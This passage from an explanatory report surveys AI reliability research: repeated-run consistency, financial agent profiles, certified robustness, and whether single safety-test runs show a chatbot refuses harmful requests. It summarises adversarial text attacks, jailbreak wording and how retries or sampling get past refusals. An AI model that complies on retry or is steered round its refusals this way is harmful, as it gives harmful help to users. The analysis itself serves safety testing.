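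Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The researchers suspect that larger models know more ways to solve a task. Another possible explanation is that an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent under the formula. For an agent with accuracy *a*, average outcome consistency can't be lower than (2*a* − 1)². This minimum is 0.36 at an accuracy of 20%, zero at 50% and 0.81 at 95%. A model that improves from 20% to 50% can therefore become less consistent because it solves some tasks only some of the time. Rabanser and colleagues note that some models were more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions, probably because they failed every time.

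The same minimum helps answer an objection that the paper discusses, that capable enough models will be reliable anyway. A model with 100% accuracy necessarily has reliable outcomes, but at 80% accuracy the score can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1, so accuracy alone is not enough to tell how reliable the outcomes are.

Both benchmarks used a single scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and a different one might change the results. The temperature setting may also make the agents look more reliable than they would be in practice, since some agents work best at higher temperatures.

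### Reliability profiles for financial agents

A model's benchmark score doesn't describe the agent that a bank runs, with its own tools, data and permissions. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a standard document for each agent in use. Their working draft, dated September 2026, is sponsored by the non-profit MLCommons. Each profile includes a claim, which tests can disprove, that the agent works reliably within four stated limits.

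| Limit | What it could be for the loan agent |
|---|---|
| Autonomy, on a scale from T0 to T4 | T2: completes several steps, but a person approves every material action |
| Domain | Mortgage applications from individuals in one country |
| Permitted and prohibited actions | May read files and draft recommendations; may not move money or write to applicants |
| Controls | Read-only access to credit data, approval before any change to a record, a log of every tool call |

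An agent's autonomy level depends on what people do, not on the settings. If the log shows that staff approve everything within seconds, the agent counts as T3, meaning it handles the whole task and requests help only when uncertain. A bank can check whether staff are reviewing the agent's proposals by inserting harmless wrong ones and counting how many they catch.

A profile has one of three levels of assurance. At the first level, the bank compiles its own documents and settings without running anything. At the second, the bank runs tests on the agent, and at the third, an independent assessor runs them. If the four limits have different levels of evidence, the headline level is the lowest of the four.

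For repeated runs, Hsu and colleagues adopt Rabanser and colleagues' measures but don't combine them into one score. They also set floors, which are conditions an agent must meet whatever its average. In their example of a coding agent, one floor is that the agent must not attempt a catastrophic action during the test, so a high success rate can't make up for one attempt to transfer money.

Each profile expires after a set period (one month in the proposal's examples), or earlier if the bank changes something important such as the model, tools or permissions. The proposal doesn't yet include results from real banks. It also leaves open how many times to repeat a test when an agent's behaviour varies, and which measures best predict real incidents.

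### When a bounded error leaves a physical loop stable

In some physical systems, errors shrink from step to step instead of growing. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys systems in which a language model helps control machines such as vehicles, robots and power grids. It uses "stable" in the control engineer's sense, which here means that the system stays within a limited distance of where it should be, though the model's output may still change from run to run.

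In the arrangement they recommend, the model only adjusts targets or settings every few seconds or minutes, and a fast conventional controller does the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model chooses a car's target speed and a cruise controller works the throttle. Let *x* be the gap between the car's speed and the ideal speed, which stays constant, and let *δ* be the model's error in choosing the target. The controller closes the gap to the target at a rate of 10% per second:

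d*x*/d*t* = −0.1(*x* − *δ*)

The gap after *t* seconds then has a limit:

|*x*(*t*)| ≤ |*x*(0)| × e^(−0.1*t*) + max |*δ*|

If the car starts 20 km/h too slow and the model's target speed is never off by more than 5 km/h, the car's speed is off by at most 7.7 km/h after 20 seconds. That maximum keeps falling toward 5 km/h because the starting error fades and the model's errors can't accumulate.

This result depends on three conditions, which Du and Chan state in general form. First, the model's error must be bounded. Second, an error in the setting must change the controller's command by at most a fixed multiple of that error (0.1 here), which is the Lipschitz condition again. Third, the controlled system must be input-to-state stable, meaning the effect of its starting point fades and limited disturbances cause only limited deviations. If the inner loop pushed the speed away from the target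 at the same rate, a gap of 1 km/h would double every seven seconds, and even a very accurate model couldn't prevent that.

Du and Chan call their result a design template, not a theorem, because these conditions must be established separately for each system. The first condition is the hardest to establish. They assume only that large errors are improbable, which is weaker than a firm limit. If 1% of targets are off by more than 5 km/h and the model sets one every ten seconds, errors of that size occur between three and four times an hour on average. They also find that nobody can yet supply such a probability for language models in general, since a model can be confident and wrong, and that almost no stability proofs exist for these systems.

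A safety filter can provide the limit instead. If the ideal speed is 50 km/h and ordinary code restricts every target to between 40 and 60 km/h, the error can't exceed 10 km/h, even if the model outputs 500. The car is then stable in the engineering sense, although 60 km/h may still be too fast outside a school.

The loan agent has no controller of this kind, so nothing returns a run to the usual path after the agent skips the credit report, and a small error at one step can lead to a large one at the end. The lender can filter individual actions, for example by blocking any recommendation until the file contains a credit report, but it has to write a rule for each mistake it wants to prevent.

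## What sampled tests can show, and what only a proof can

A lender can write filters for the mistakes it foresees, but it needs tests to find out how often the system makes others. If a sample of cases produces no failures, the lender can estimate an upper limit on the overall failure rate, but it can't rule out a rare input that fails every time. Ruling one out takes a proof that covers every input in a stated set. Researchers can produce such proofs for small models and for a few narrow kinds of change to text.

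### What 300 clean runs support

Suppose a system fails on a share *p* of cases and a tester draws *n* cases at random. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were 1%, 300 tests would all pass only 4.9% of the time, and a higher failure rate would make a clean result even less likely. After 300 clean runs, the tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%. In general:

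Upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. The same rule gives the limit of almost 6% for Subramanian's 50 pairs. The rule is inaccurate for very small samples, where the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), gives Suzuki's 45% for five runs. A limit of 0.1% requires 3,000 runs without a failure, and a limit of one in a million requires three million. A single failure in 300 runs raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

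The rule holds only if the tests are independent draws from the same population as the cases the lender will process. Three hundred reruns of one file give a limit only for that file. Three hundred letters made by rewording ten originals are weaker evidence than 300 separate letters, because versions of the same letter tend to pass or fail together. If brokers later start writing letters for many applicants, a limit from earlier tests may no longer apply.

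The limit is also an average over the population. Suppose one in 200 applicants is paid in a foreign currency, and the system fails for all of them. A set of 300 random tests has a 22% chance of including none of these applicants.

### Random changes and deliberate search

Random testing can badly underestimate the worst case when a model has many inputs. Suppose a model adds up 100 numbers and approves an applicant if the total is above zero, and one applicant's total is 3. Each number may be off by up to 0.1. If the errors are drawn independently and uniformly from that range, they mostly cancel, and the total's standard deviation is only 0.58. Fewer than one random perturbation in a million would reverse the approval. But lowering every number by 0.1 reduces the total by 10, which changes the approval to a denial.

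For a neural network, a search program can find the harmful direction from the gradient, which measures how the score responds to a small change in each input. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps in that direction and pulls the input back whenever it leaves the permitted range. Words can't change by small steps, so the HotFlip method uses the gradient to choose which token to substitute. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compares HotFlip's choices with random substitutions at the same positions, which separates the effect of the search from the effect of merely damaging the text.

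Other attacks need only the model's answers. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran two of them against Vicuna, an open language model, with several defences in place. With the best defence, Vicuna correctly classified 91% of ordinary film reviews as positive or negative, but an attack called TextBugger still succeeded 41% of the time.

A search that finds no failing inputs doesn't prove that none exist. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work. SoundnessBench, a set of test problems, contains networks with failing inputs that its designers deliberately made hard for projected gradient descent to find.

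### From a margin to a certificate

If the permitted changes form a short list, the tester can try them all. FICO scores run from 300 to 850, so 551 runs cover every score the lender's coded rule could receive, with the other fields held fixed. If the program is deterministic, these runs amount to a proof.

Inputs that vary continuously require a calculation instead. Suppose a model computes the score 2*a* − *b* and approves if the score is above zero, and each input may be off by at most 0.1. An error in *a* moves the score by up to 0.2 and an error in *b* by up to 0.1, so the score moves by at most 0.3. Any decision whose score is more than 0.3 from zero therefore has a certificate. If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.7, the score is 0.5, and no permitted error can reverse the approval. If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.8, the score is only 0.2, and lowering *a* to 0.4 while raising *b* to 0.9 turns the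 approval into a denial.

A neural network chains many such sums together, with a non-linear step between layers. A common choice is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Interval bound propagation follows the lowest and highest possible value through every step. Here is a tiny network with invented weights:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*a* + *b*)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*a* − *b*)

score = *h*₁ − *h*₂

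If *a* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.2 and 0.4, then *h*₁ lies between 0.6 and 1.0 and *h*₂ between 0 and 0.4. The score can't be lower than 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the network approves scores above 0.1, it is certain to approve every input in these ranges.

If the cut-off is 0.3, the method can't certify the approval, even though no permitted input would reverse it. Because *a* is never smaller than *b* in this range, the score is (*a* + *b*) − (*a* − *b*) = 2*b*, which is at least 0.4. The interval is too wide because it combines the lowest *h*₁, which requires *a* to be 0.4, with the highest *h*₂, which requires *a* to be 0.6.

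Linear bound propagation reduces this problem by recording how each unit depends on the original inputs. In the example, it would find the formula 2*b* and certify the approval. But when a ReLU's input could be either positive or negative, the method has to enclose the function's bend between two straight lines, which makes the bounds looser. Cohen and colleagues call such methods conservative, because the methods produce valid certificates but may fail to certify a stable decision.

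### Exact checks of small networks

An exact method settles every case if it has enough time. One approach splits each uncertain ReLU into two cases, one where its input is positive and one where it isn't. The unit is linear in each case. Thirty uncertain units can produce over a billion combinations, so the program computes bounds as it goes and stops exploring a branch once the bounds settle it.

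A tester can also encode the network for an SMT solver and have it search for an input in the permitted range that changes the decision. If the solver returns "unsat", no such input exists and the decision is certified for that range. If it returns "sat", it supplies a failing input. A timeout leaves the result unknown, and as with the solver queries about software, reordering the statements might be enough to cause one.

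Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, combined linear bounds with case splitting. In the main track, it proved 1,982 properties and found failing inputs for another 1,182. The networks ranged from aircraft collision-avoidance models with 300 neurons to an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some problems for that classifier allowed only one pixel to change.

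Certified accuracy is the share of test cases that a model provably gets right for every permitted change. The table shows results for some of the image classifiers used for one of the competition's benchmarks. Each pixel may change by up to the stated amount on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test images | Permitted change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsettled after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
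| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wider network | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

These networks had special training meant to make them provably stable. The wider network is slightly more accurate but has a lower certified accuracy, and the extra timeouts alone could explain why its certified accuracy is lower.

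Verification programs can also be wrong. Eight of the competition's 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or reported finding a failing input without supplying it. The winner made one such error and the fourth-placed tool made 94. The organisers want every tool to eventually produce proofs that other programs can check.

Ladner and colleagues note that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but the network itself runs with limited precision and rounds its results. If a certificate depends on a margin of 0.00001 and a server's batch size can shift the score by 0.06, the certificate doesn't cover what the server does. The competition reran each claimed failing input with one fixed software version to make its judgments repeatable, but another version might give a different result for an input very close to a boundary.

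### Tree models

Decision trees are easier to check because they compare inputs with cut-offs. Each final branch, or leaf, covers a range of values for each input. The tester lists the leaves that the permitted changes can reach, and if they all give the same decision, the decision is stable. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows that the time needed grows only in proportion to the size of the tree.

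Most practical tree models add up the outputs of many trees. The tester could add the lowest reachable output of every tree, but a single input may not be able to produce all of those outputs. Suppose two trees both split at a credit score of 680. Below 680, the first gives −1 and the second gives +2. From 680 upward, the first gives +2 and the second gives −1. Their sum is always 1, so the model always approves. Adding the lowest outputs gives −2, which makes a denial look possible when it isn't.

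An exact check has to find combinations of leaves that some input can reach. This problem is NP-complete for large collections of trees, which means no known method solves every instance quickly. Chen and colleagues' algorithm avoids the full search by computing how large a change is certain to be harmless, and it gave tight limits for models with hundreds of deep trees. *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (2019) used an SMT solver for the exact problem, also with hundreds of trees, and found that a model's confidence was a poor guide to stability. A lender with such a model can't skip the check just because a score is far from the cut-off.

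### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network at all. The system makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them, and returns the most common decision. Cohen and colleagues use normally distributed noise with standard deviation *σ*. If the winning decision has probability *p* under this noise, and there are only two possible decisions, the vote can't change within the radius

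*R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For *p* = 0.9, it gives 1.28, so with *σ* = 0.5 the radius is 0.64. The radius is a straight-line distance, so the change could be 0.64 in one input or 0.064 in each of 100 inputs.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the input and move with it, and 90% of them produce an approval. The least stable model consistent with that 90% has a flat boundary perpendicular to the input's path, 1.28 standard deviations from the cloud's centre. If the input moves by 0.3, the approval probability is still at least 75%. It falls to 50% when the centre reaches the boundary, after a move of 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64. Cohen and colleagues prove that every other model with the same approval probability is at least as stable, and that no larger radius can be guaranteed from this probability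 alone.

In practice, *p* has to be estimated from a sample. If 300 noisy copies all produce an approval, the 3/*n* rule gives 95% confidence that *p* is at least 0.99, and so a radius of 1.16. If 90 of 100 copies produce an approval, the tester has to use the lower confidence limit of about 0.84 instead of 0.9, which reduces the radius from 0.64 to 0.49. Sampling supports a claim about the worst input here because the theorem limits how fast the vote can change. Ordinary testing of an unknown model provides no such limit. The guarantee covers only the vote, so the underlying model may still change its decision after a tiny edit.

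To certify each image, Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies and a confidence level of 99.9%. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the system reached 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, and its ordinary accuracy was 67%. Adding more noise allowed larger radii but removed more detail from the images. At a radius of 3, certified accuracy was 12% and ordinary accuracy was 44%.

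The method that gives the system this stability also makes it nondeterministic. Suppose an application has a 51% probability of approval under noise. A vote over all possible noise would approve it, but a vote over 100 copies with random noise would produce more denials than approvals about 38% of the time. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the system abstain when the vote is close, which happened for 12% of ImageNet photographs with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An applicant near the boundary might still get an approval on one run and no decision on the next.

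Fixing the random seed would make reruns match, but the confidence statement relies on the noise being chosen independently of the input. Someone who knew the seed could search for an input that wins the vote only because of the noise that seed produces.

### How far certificates reach for language models

Language models are harder to bound than ordinary image classifiers because their attention layers multiply pairs of numbers that may both be uncertain, and flat planes fit the resulting curved surface badly. If two such numbers both lie between 0 and 1, each is a valid upper bound for their product. For 0.9 and 0.1, the product is 0.09, but a method that always uses the first number gets a bound of 0.9, ten times too high. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) combine both bounds in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*. Their method gave tighter results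 on most of 1,400 tasks, but they tested it on small sentiment classifiers and describe the field as still at a very early stage. The method in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also verified many cases that earlier methods could not, and its advantage was larger in deeper networks.

Memory is another limit. Standard verification programs keep the model's weights and all the coefficients of the bounds on one chip, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026). The paper adapts methods from model training to spread them over several chips.

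One of the larger models with a published result is GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, over 500 times fewer than Llama 3.3 70B. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether GPT-2's most probable next token stays the same when the numbers that represent the text shift slightly. The method compares the 20 leading candidates directly, and for the other 50,000 or so it uses a limit on how fast their scores can change. The researchers estimated that limit from samples and doubled it for safety, so the result is not a complete proof. It also covers only one token, which would be enough only for a one-word decision.

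Smoothing can handle larger models because it needs only their answers. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) notes that normally distributed noise makes no sense for tokens, because no token is close to "score" in the way that one shade of grey is close to another. Text methods instead hide or replace random words. Suppose a letter has 20 words and each copy keeps four of them at random. If someone changes two words, 63% of the copies contain neither, so the change can affect at most 37% of the votes. A decision that won 95% of the votes keeps at least 58% and still wins. With three changed words, the guaranteed share falls to 44%, less than a majority, so the certificate covers only two changed words.

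Wang and colleagues applied a version of this method to ChatGPT-3.5, with 1,000 altered copies of each input and 95% confidence. The certificates covered an average of 1.58 changed words for film reviews, 3.51 for news articles and 1.16 for school mathematics problems. These figures may be too high. The argument requires two inputs to become identical once the changed words are hidden, but the researchers filled the gaps with synonyms, which can depend on the hidden words. They also calculated the figures after a language model had removed the less important words, and changing a word could alter which ones it removes.

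### Why "same meaning" resists proof

A certificate for the next token or for two changed words doesn't prove that a loan decision will stay the same when the file is reworded. A proof needs a precisely defined set of inputs, and nobody can list every text with the same meaning as the original, so researchers use sets that only approximate that list.

A limit on changed words has the same fault as a limit on changed characters, because it lets 672 become 700. A loan model certified to give the same decision for every change within that limit would have to ignore the credit score. The mathematics result has the same problem, because replacing one number in a problem should usually change the answer. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) found that fewer than half of six leading models adapted when changing one negation or unit altered what a task required.

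A paraphrase can change most of the words in a text, so *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) measures paraphrases by the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model uses to represent a text's meaning. But another neural network produces the embeddings, and nothing guarantees that texts within a given distance mean the same thing.

The safeNLP competition benchmark shows what a proof about embeddings can cover. Its designers wrote variations of each sentence, converted each variation into an embedding of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. Tools then had to prove that a small classifier with 128 hidden units gave every point in the box the same label. The proof doesn't cover the much larger model that produces the embeddings. The box may also miss paraphrases that nobody wrote and include sentences with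 a different meaning. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) draws similar boxes around GPT-2's internal values for paraphrases of a sentence, and those boxes also depend on which paraphrases the researchers include.

A list of approved synonyms is more practical. If 20 words in a letter have five acceptable versions each, there are about 95 trillion possible letters, far too many to test. Interval bounds can cover all of them at once by using ranges that contain the numbers representing each word's five versions. The resulting certificate wouldn't cover a letter in which the applicant reorders a sentence or uses a synonym that isn't on the list.

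## Whether one repeatable test run shows that a system is safe

Proofs cover very little of what a large language model can do, so safety testers mostly run the model and look at its answers. Many benchmarks send each harmful request only once and record whether the model refuses. The argument that one run is enough has three steps:

1. The tester sends a harmful request and observes a refusal.
2. The system is deterministic, so it will refuse whenever it receives the same request.
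3. The test therefore describes how the system will behave in use.

Suppose the lender offers applicants a chatbot, and it refuses when a tester asks how to forge a payslip. To conclude from this that the chatbot is safe, we must assume that the tester labelled the reply correctly, that the chatbot runs in use exactly as it did in the test, and that applicants ask in the same words as the tester.

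### How often refusals change between runs

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) tested how consistently four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters refused 876 harmful requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0). Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

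Larsen scores each prompt with a Safety Stability Index:

Index = number of replies with the most common label / total number of replies

If a model receives the same request 20 times and refuses it 14 times, partly answers it four times and complies twice, the index is 14/20, or 0.7. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8. The index measures consistency, not safety, so a model that explains how to forge a payslip in all 20 replies gets the maximum score of 1.

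The table shows the average index and the share of prompts that received more than one label.

| Model | Average index | Changed label in 20 runs | In five runs at temperature 0 | In five runs at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.965 | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.944 | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.938 | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.938 | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

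The headline range of 18% to 28% combines results from four temperatures, but a chatbot normally runs at one, so the range doesn't describe any single deployment. It also counts changes between a refusal and a partial answer. On average, 24.9% of prompts changed label, but this falls to 17.8% if partial answers count as compliance and 11.4% if they count as refusals.

Most of the unstable prompts seem to have been about copyrighted text. Of the 112 prompts in that category, 89% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. The categories are rough because Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword. A tester worried about weapons or fraud can expect a lower rate of change than the overall rate.

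### When the judge changes its mind

At temperature zero, where the seed should have no effect, the label still changed for 5% to 12% of prompts. Larsen used ordinary serving software without a deterministic mode, so rounding noise could alter the replies. All five replies matched exactly for 73.4% of prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, but for only 17.6% with Qwen 2.5 7B.

The judge also caused some of the label changes. It ran at its provider's default temperature of 1.0 and sometimes gave different labels to identical texts. Qwen 2.5 gave the same reply all five times to 154 prompts, but the judge's labels varied on nine of them. Llama gave the same reply all five times to 643 prompts, and the judge's labels varied on one. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the other prompts, it could account for about 51 of the 81 prompts that changed label with Qwen 2.5, but only one or two of the 45 with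 Llama. These estimates are rough, since replies that never vary may be easier to label than the rest.

A deterministic judge would repeat its verdicts, but they could still be wrong. Larsen had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the replies of two of the models, and the judges agreed on 89.1% of them. Claude, the first judge, labelled 2,915 replies as full compliance, but the second labelled 940 of those as refusals. Whether a reply counts as a refusal can therefore depend heavily on the judge. When Larsen counted only replies on which the judges agreed, the share of prompts that changed label fell from 26.8% to 17.5%.

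Refusal rates, like the accuracy scores in Pinhanez and colleagues' study, can vary much less between runs than individual answers do. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reran the same models with greedy decoding and found that only 12% to 58% of the replies matched exactly, while 1.0% to 4.3% of the refusal verdicts changed. The verdict changes nearly cancelled out, and the study's summary score moved by at most 0.010.

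### How many runs it takes to catch a harmful answer

Suppose the chatbot runs at a temperature above zero and answers the payslip request harmfully with probability *q*, independently on each run. The probability that all *k* runs look safe is then (1 − *q*)^*k*. If *q* is 30%, the chatbot has a 70% chance of passing one run, a 34% chance of passing three and a 3% chance of passing ten. If *q* is 5%, it has a 60% chance of passing ten runs, and the tester needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer.

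Larsen recommends far fewer runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, the study used the second judge's labels to calculate how often the majority label from a small number of runs matches the majority label from the full set.

| Temperature | One run | Three runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |
| All four together | 92.5% | 95.1% |

The full set is five runs for a single temperature and 20 for all four combined. Larsen concludes that one run is enough at temperature zero, three are enough at 0.3, and testers who mix temperatures need ten.

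These figures show how quickly a tester finds the model's usual answer, not how quickly they find its harmful ones. The chatbot usually refuses the payslip request but helps with forgery three times in ten, so a single run that produces a refusal agrees with the majority. With three runs, the majority is a refusal 78% of the time, and Larsen's method would count each of those results as correct. A safety tester would usually want to count any harmful answer as a failure.

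Users can also retry a prompt that the model refuses. In 454 (13%) of Larsen's 3,504 combinations of model and prompt, the model complied at least once in 20 runs. For these combinations, a user would need a median of two attempts, so about half of them complied in at least half of their runs, which even a short test would probably reveal. The rest are harder to find, and 20 runs would often miss a prompt with a compliance rate well below 1 in 20.

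### Harmful answers that greedy decoding leaves out

A test at temperature zero may miss even fairly common harmful answers. Suppose the first token decides whether the chatbot helps forge the payslip, and the refusing token has a probability of 70%. At temperature zero, the chatbot always picks the most likely token, so it would pass all of 1,000 test runs. If the lender runs it at temperature 1, it helps with the forgery 30% of the time.

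Joshi and colleagues object to deterministic safety tests mainly because many products generate several answers, whether because users can press a "regenerate" button or because software picks the best of a batch. Even if only 1% of answers are harmful, 16 samples will include at least one harmful answer about 15% of the time.

They support the objection with figures for seven models, comparing the share of attack prompts that succeed under greedy decoding with the share that succeed at least once in eight samples. They also calculate how much of the eight-sample risk the greedy test misses. Here are the results for three of the models.

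| Model | Greedy | Eight samples | Share of risk missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 32% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3% | 28% | 89% |

They infer that more capable models hide more of their risk. But the text accompanying the figures refers to "our simulations", so the figures are more useful as an illustration of the argument than as evidence for it. The comparison also changes both the decoding method and the number of attempts. If every prompt had a 5% chance of a harmful answer, one sample would produce a harmful answer 5% of the time and eight samples would produce at least one 34% of the time, so most of the increase would come from the extra attempts.

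Measured differences between temperatures can be small. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) sent each prompt to a model 100 times per temperature. The failure rate was 5.5% at temperature zero, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. Testing only at temperature zero would have underestimated the chance that a single answer at 1.0 fails by about two percentage points. These rates are averages over prompts, so they don't show whether a few prompts failed every time or many failed occasionally. In Larsen's study, full compliance was least common at temperature 1.0, at 3.0% of replies, possibly because some replies were too incoherent to be useful.

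*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) provides more evidence against large hidden risks, but only for prompts that models had answered harmlessly, without refusing, under greedy decoding. At temperature 2.0, an unusually high setting, only 0.72% to 1.40% of the sampled answers to these prompts were harmful.

That result doesn't cover the payslip request, which the chatbot refuses. On prompts that models refused under greedy decoding, 43% of the samples at temperature 2 differed from the greedy reply within the first four tokens. About half of these did not begin with a recognised refusal. The paper's remedy is to generate the first few tokens greedily and keep them if they form a refusal. Otherwise, the system samples as usual. The decision to refuse then no longer depends on the random draw, but the wording of other answers can still vary.

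### What temperature zero does to a test score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, objects on statistical grounds to lowering the temperature just to make a score steadier. He considers a test with one-token answers in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. In a refusal test, the model would almost always refuse some requests, almost never refuse others, and refuse the rest at rates spread evenly in between.

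If a model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a test's questions, the variance between questions at temperature 1 is 1/12, because some are harder than others. The variance between runs of the same question averages 1/6, so the total variance of a single answer's score is 1/4. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below one half becomes 0. The variance between runs disappears, but the variance between questions triples to 1/4.

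The total for a single run is therefore the same at both temperatures. The difference is that a tester at temperature 1 can reduce it by running each question *K* times:

Variance per question = 1/12 + 1/(6*K*)

At temperature zero, the variance of the question scores stays at 1/4 no matter how many times the tester repeats the questions. For a test with 100 independent questions, the standard error of the overall score is therefore 0.05.

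| Test | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Temperature 0, any number of runs | 5.0 points |
| Temperature 1, one run | 5.0 points |
| Temperature 1, four runs | 3.5 points |
| Temperature 1, very many runs | 2.9 points |

Getting exactly the same score on every greedy run does not show that the score is precise, because a different set of 100 questions from the same source could easily give a result several points away.

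Greedy decoding can also bias the score. In Miller's second example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly across questions from one third to 1. The average at temperature 1 is 67%, but greedy decoding gives 75%, because three quarters of the questions have a chance above one half. In a refusal test, this would make the model look safer than it is at temperature 1. If the chances ranged from 0 to two thirds instead, the average would be 33% and the greedy score 25%, so the model would look less safe than it is.

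For one-token answers, Miller recommends recording the probability of each answer instead of sampling. A single run would then show that the chatbot has a 30% chance of helping with forgery at temperature 1, even if it always refuses under greedy decoding. For longer answers, he recommends running the test repeatedly at the original temperature, because no single token's probability gives the chance that the whole text will be harmful.

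Testing at one temperature may still be enough to compare models. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) measured the cultural values that twenty models express, and tested eleven of them at a second temperature. The models stayed in much the same order across temperatures, languages, topics and roles, even where scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. The test has no right or wrong answers, so this may not carry over to safety tests. A lender choosing the safer of two chatbots could perhaps rely on such a ranking, but would not learn from it how often either one gives harmful answers.

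### A chatbot that runs exactly as it did in the test

The best reply to both objections is the exception Miller makes to his advice when "the purpose is to study the model at the new temperature". If the lender runs the chatbot at temperature zero, on batch-invariant software, with the same model and instructions as in the test, then the tester should study that system. Applicants never receive a sampled answer, so the 30% chance of a harmful one at temperature 1 doesn't affect them. The chatbot will give the same refusal to the same request every time, even if the applicant presses "regenerate".

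In this case the second step of the argument holds, but the third still fails because it extends the result to requests the tester never sent. "How do I forge a payslip?" and "How would a character in my novel forge a payslip?" are different inputs. Asking the first question after ten minutes of friendly conversation also changes the input, because the model processes the earlier messages too. Larsen used the collections' plain requests, without jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's refusals), and notes that jailbreaks might produce different results.

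The probabilities that greedy decoding ignores show how close a refusal is to changing. A rewording can reverse a refusal that has a probability of 70% much more easily than one that has a probability of 99.9%. Testing at a higher temperature can therefore reveal weak refusals, even if the lender will only run the chatbot at a temperature of zero.

Determinism can also help an attacker. Joshi and colleagues note that once somebody finds a harmful prompt, a deterministic system makes the attack reliably reproducible. An attack that works 30% of the time at temperature 1 fails for most people on the first attempt, but at temperature zero it either never works or works for everybody who copies it.

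Repeating the test doesn't show how the system responds to other wordings. On a fully deterministic system, 300 runs of the payslip request count as one observation, so to use the 3/*n* rule with *n* = 300, the tester needs to run 300 different requests once each.

The result also applies only to the version the tester used, since a change to the model, software or instructions can alter replies that never varied before. Larsen's figure of 98.7% for one greedy run came from repeated runs of an unchanged model, so it doesn't indicate how many refusals would remain after an update.

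### Repeatable answers that are wrong

Even if the wording and version never change, a model can repeat the same mistake indefinitely. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of genes from a lung cancer study. The table listed how much each gene's activity differed between two types of tissue, along with an adjusted p-value, which indicates how easily chance could produce the difference. The models had to select genes using only this table. Each model did each task ten times at temperature zero.

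Riasat compares lists with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of genes that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. Repeated runs usually produced identical lists, with an index of 1, but their agreement with the reference lists, which came from standard statistical software, was often much lower.

| Result | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the reference: genes with an adjusted p-value between 0.05 and 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
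| Agreement with the reference: the 20 most promising of 127 borderline genes | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Names per run that were not in the table | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The first task has one correct answer, a list of 35 genes that a line of code could find by filtering a column. Gemini's score is consistent with a list of about 125 genes that includes all 35, so Gemini may have returned nearly every borderline gene in the table.

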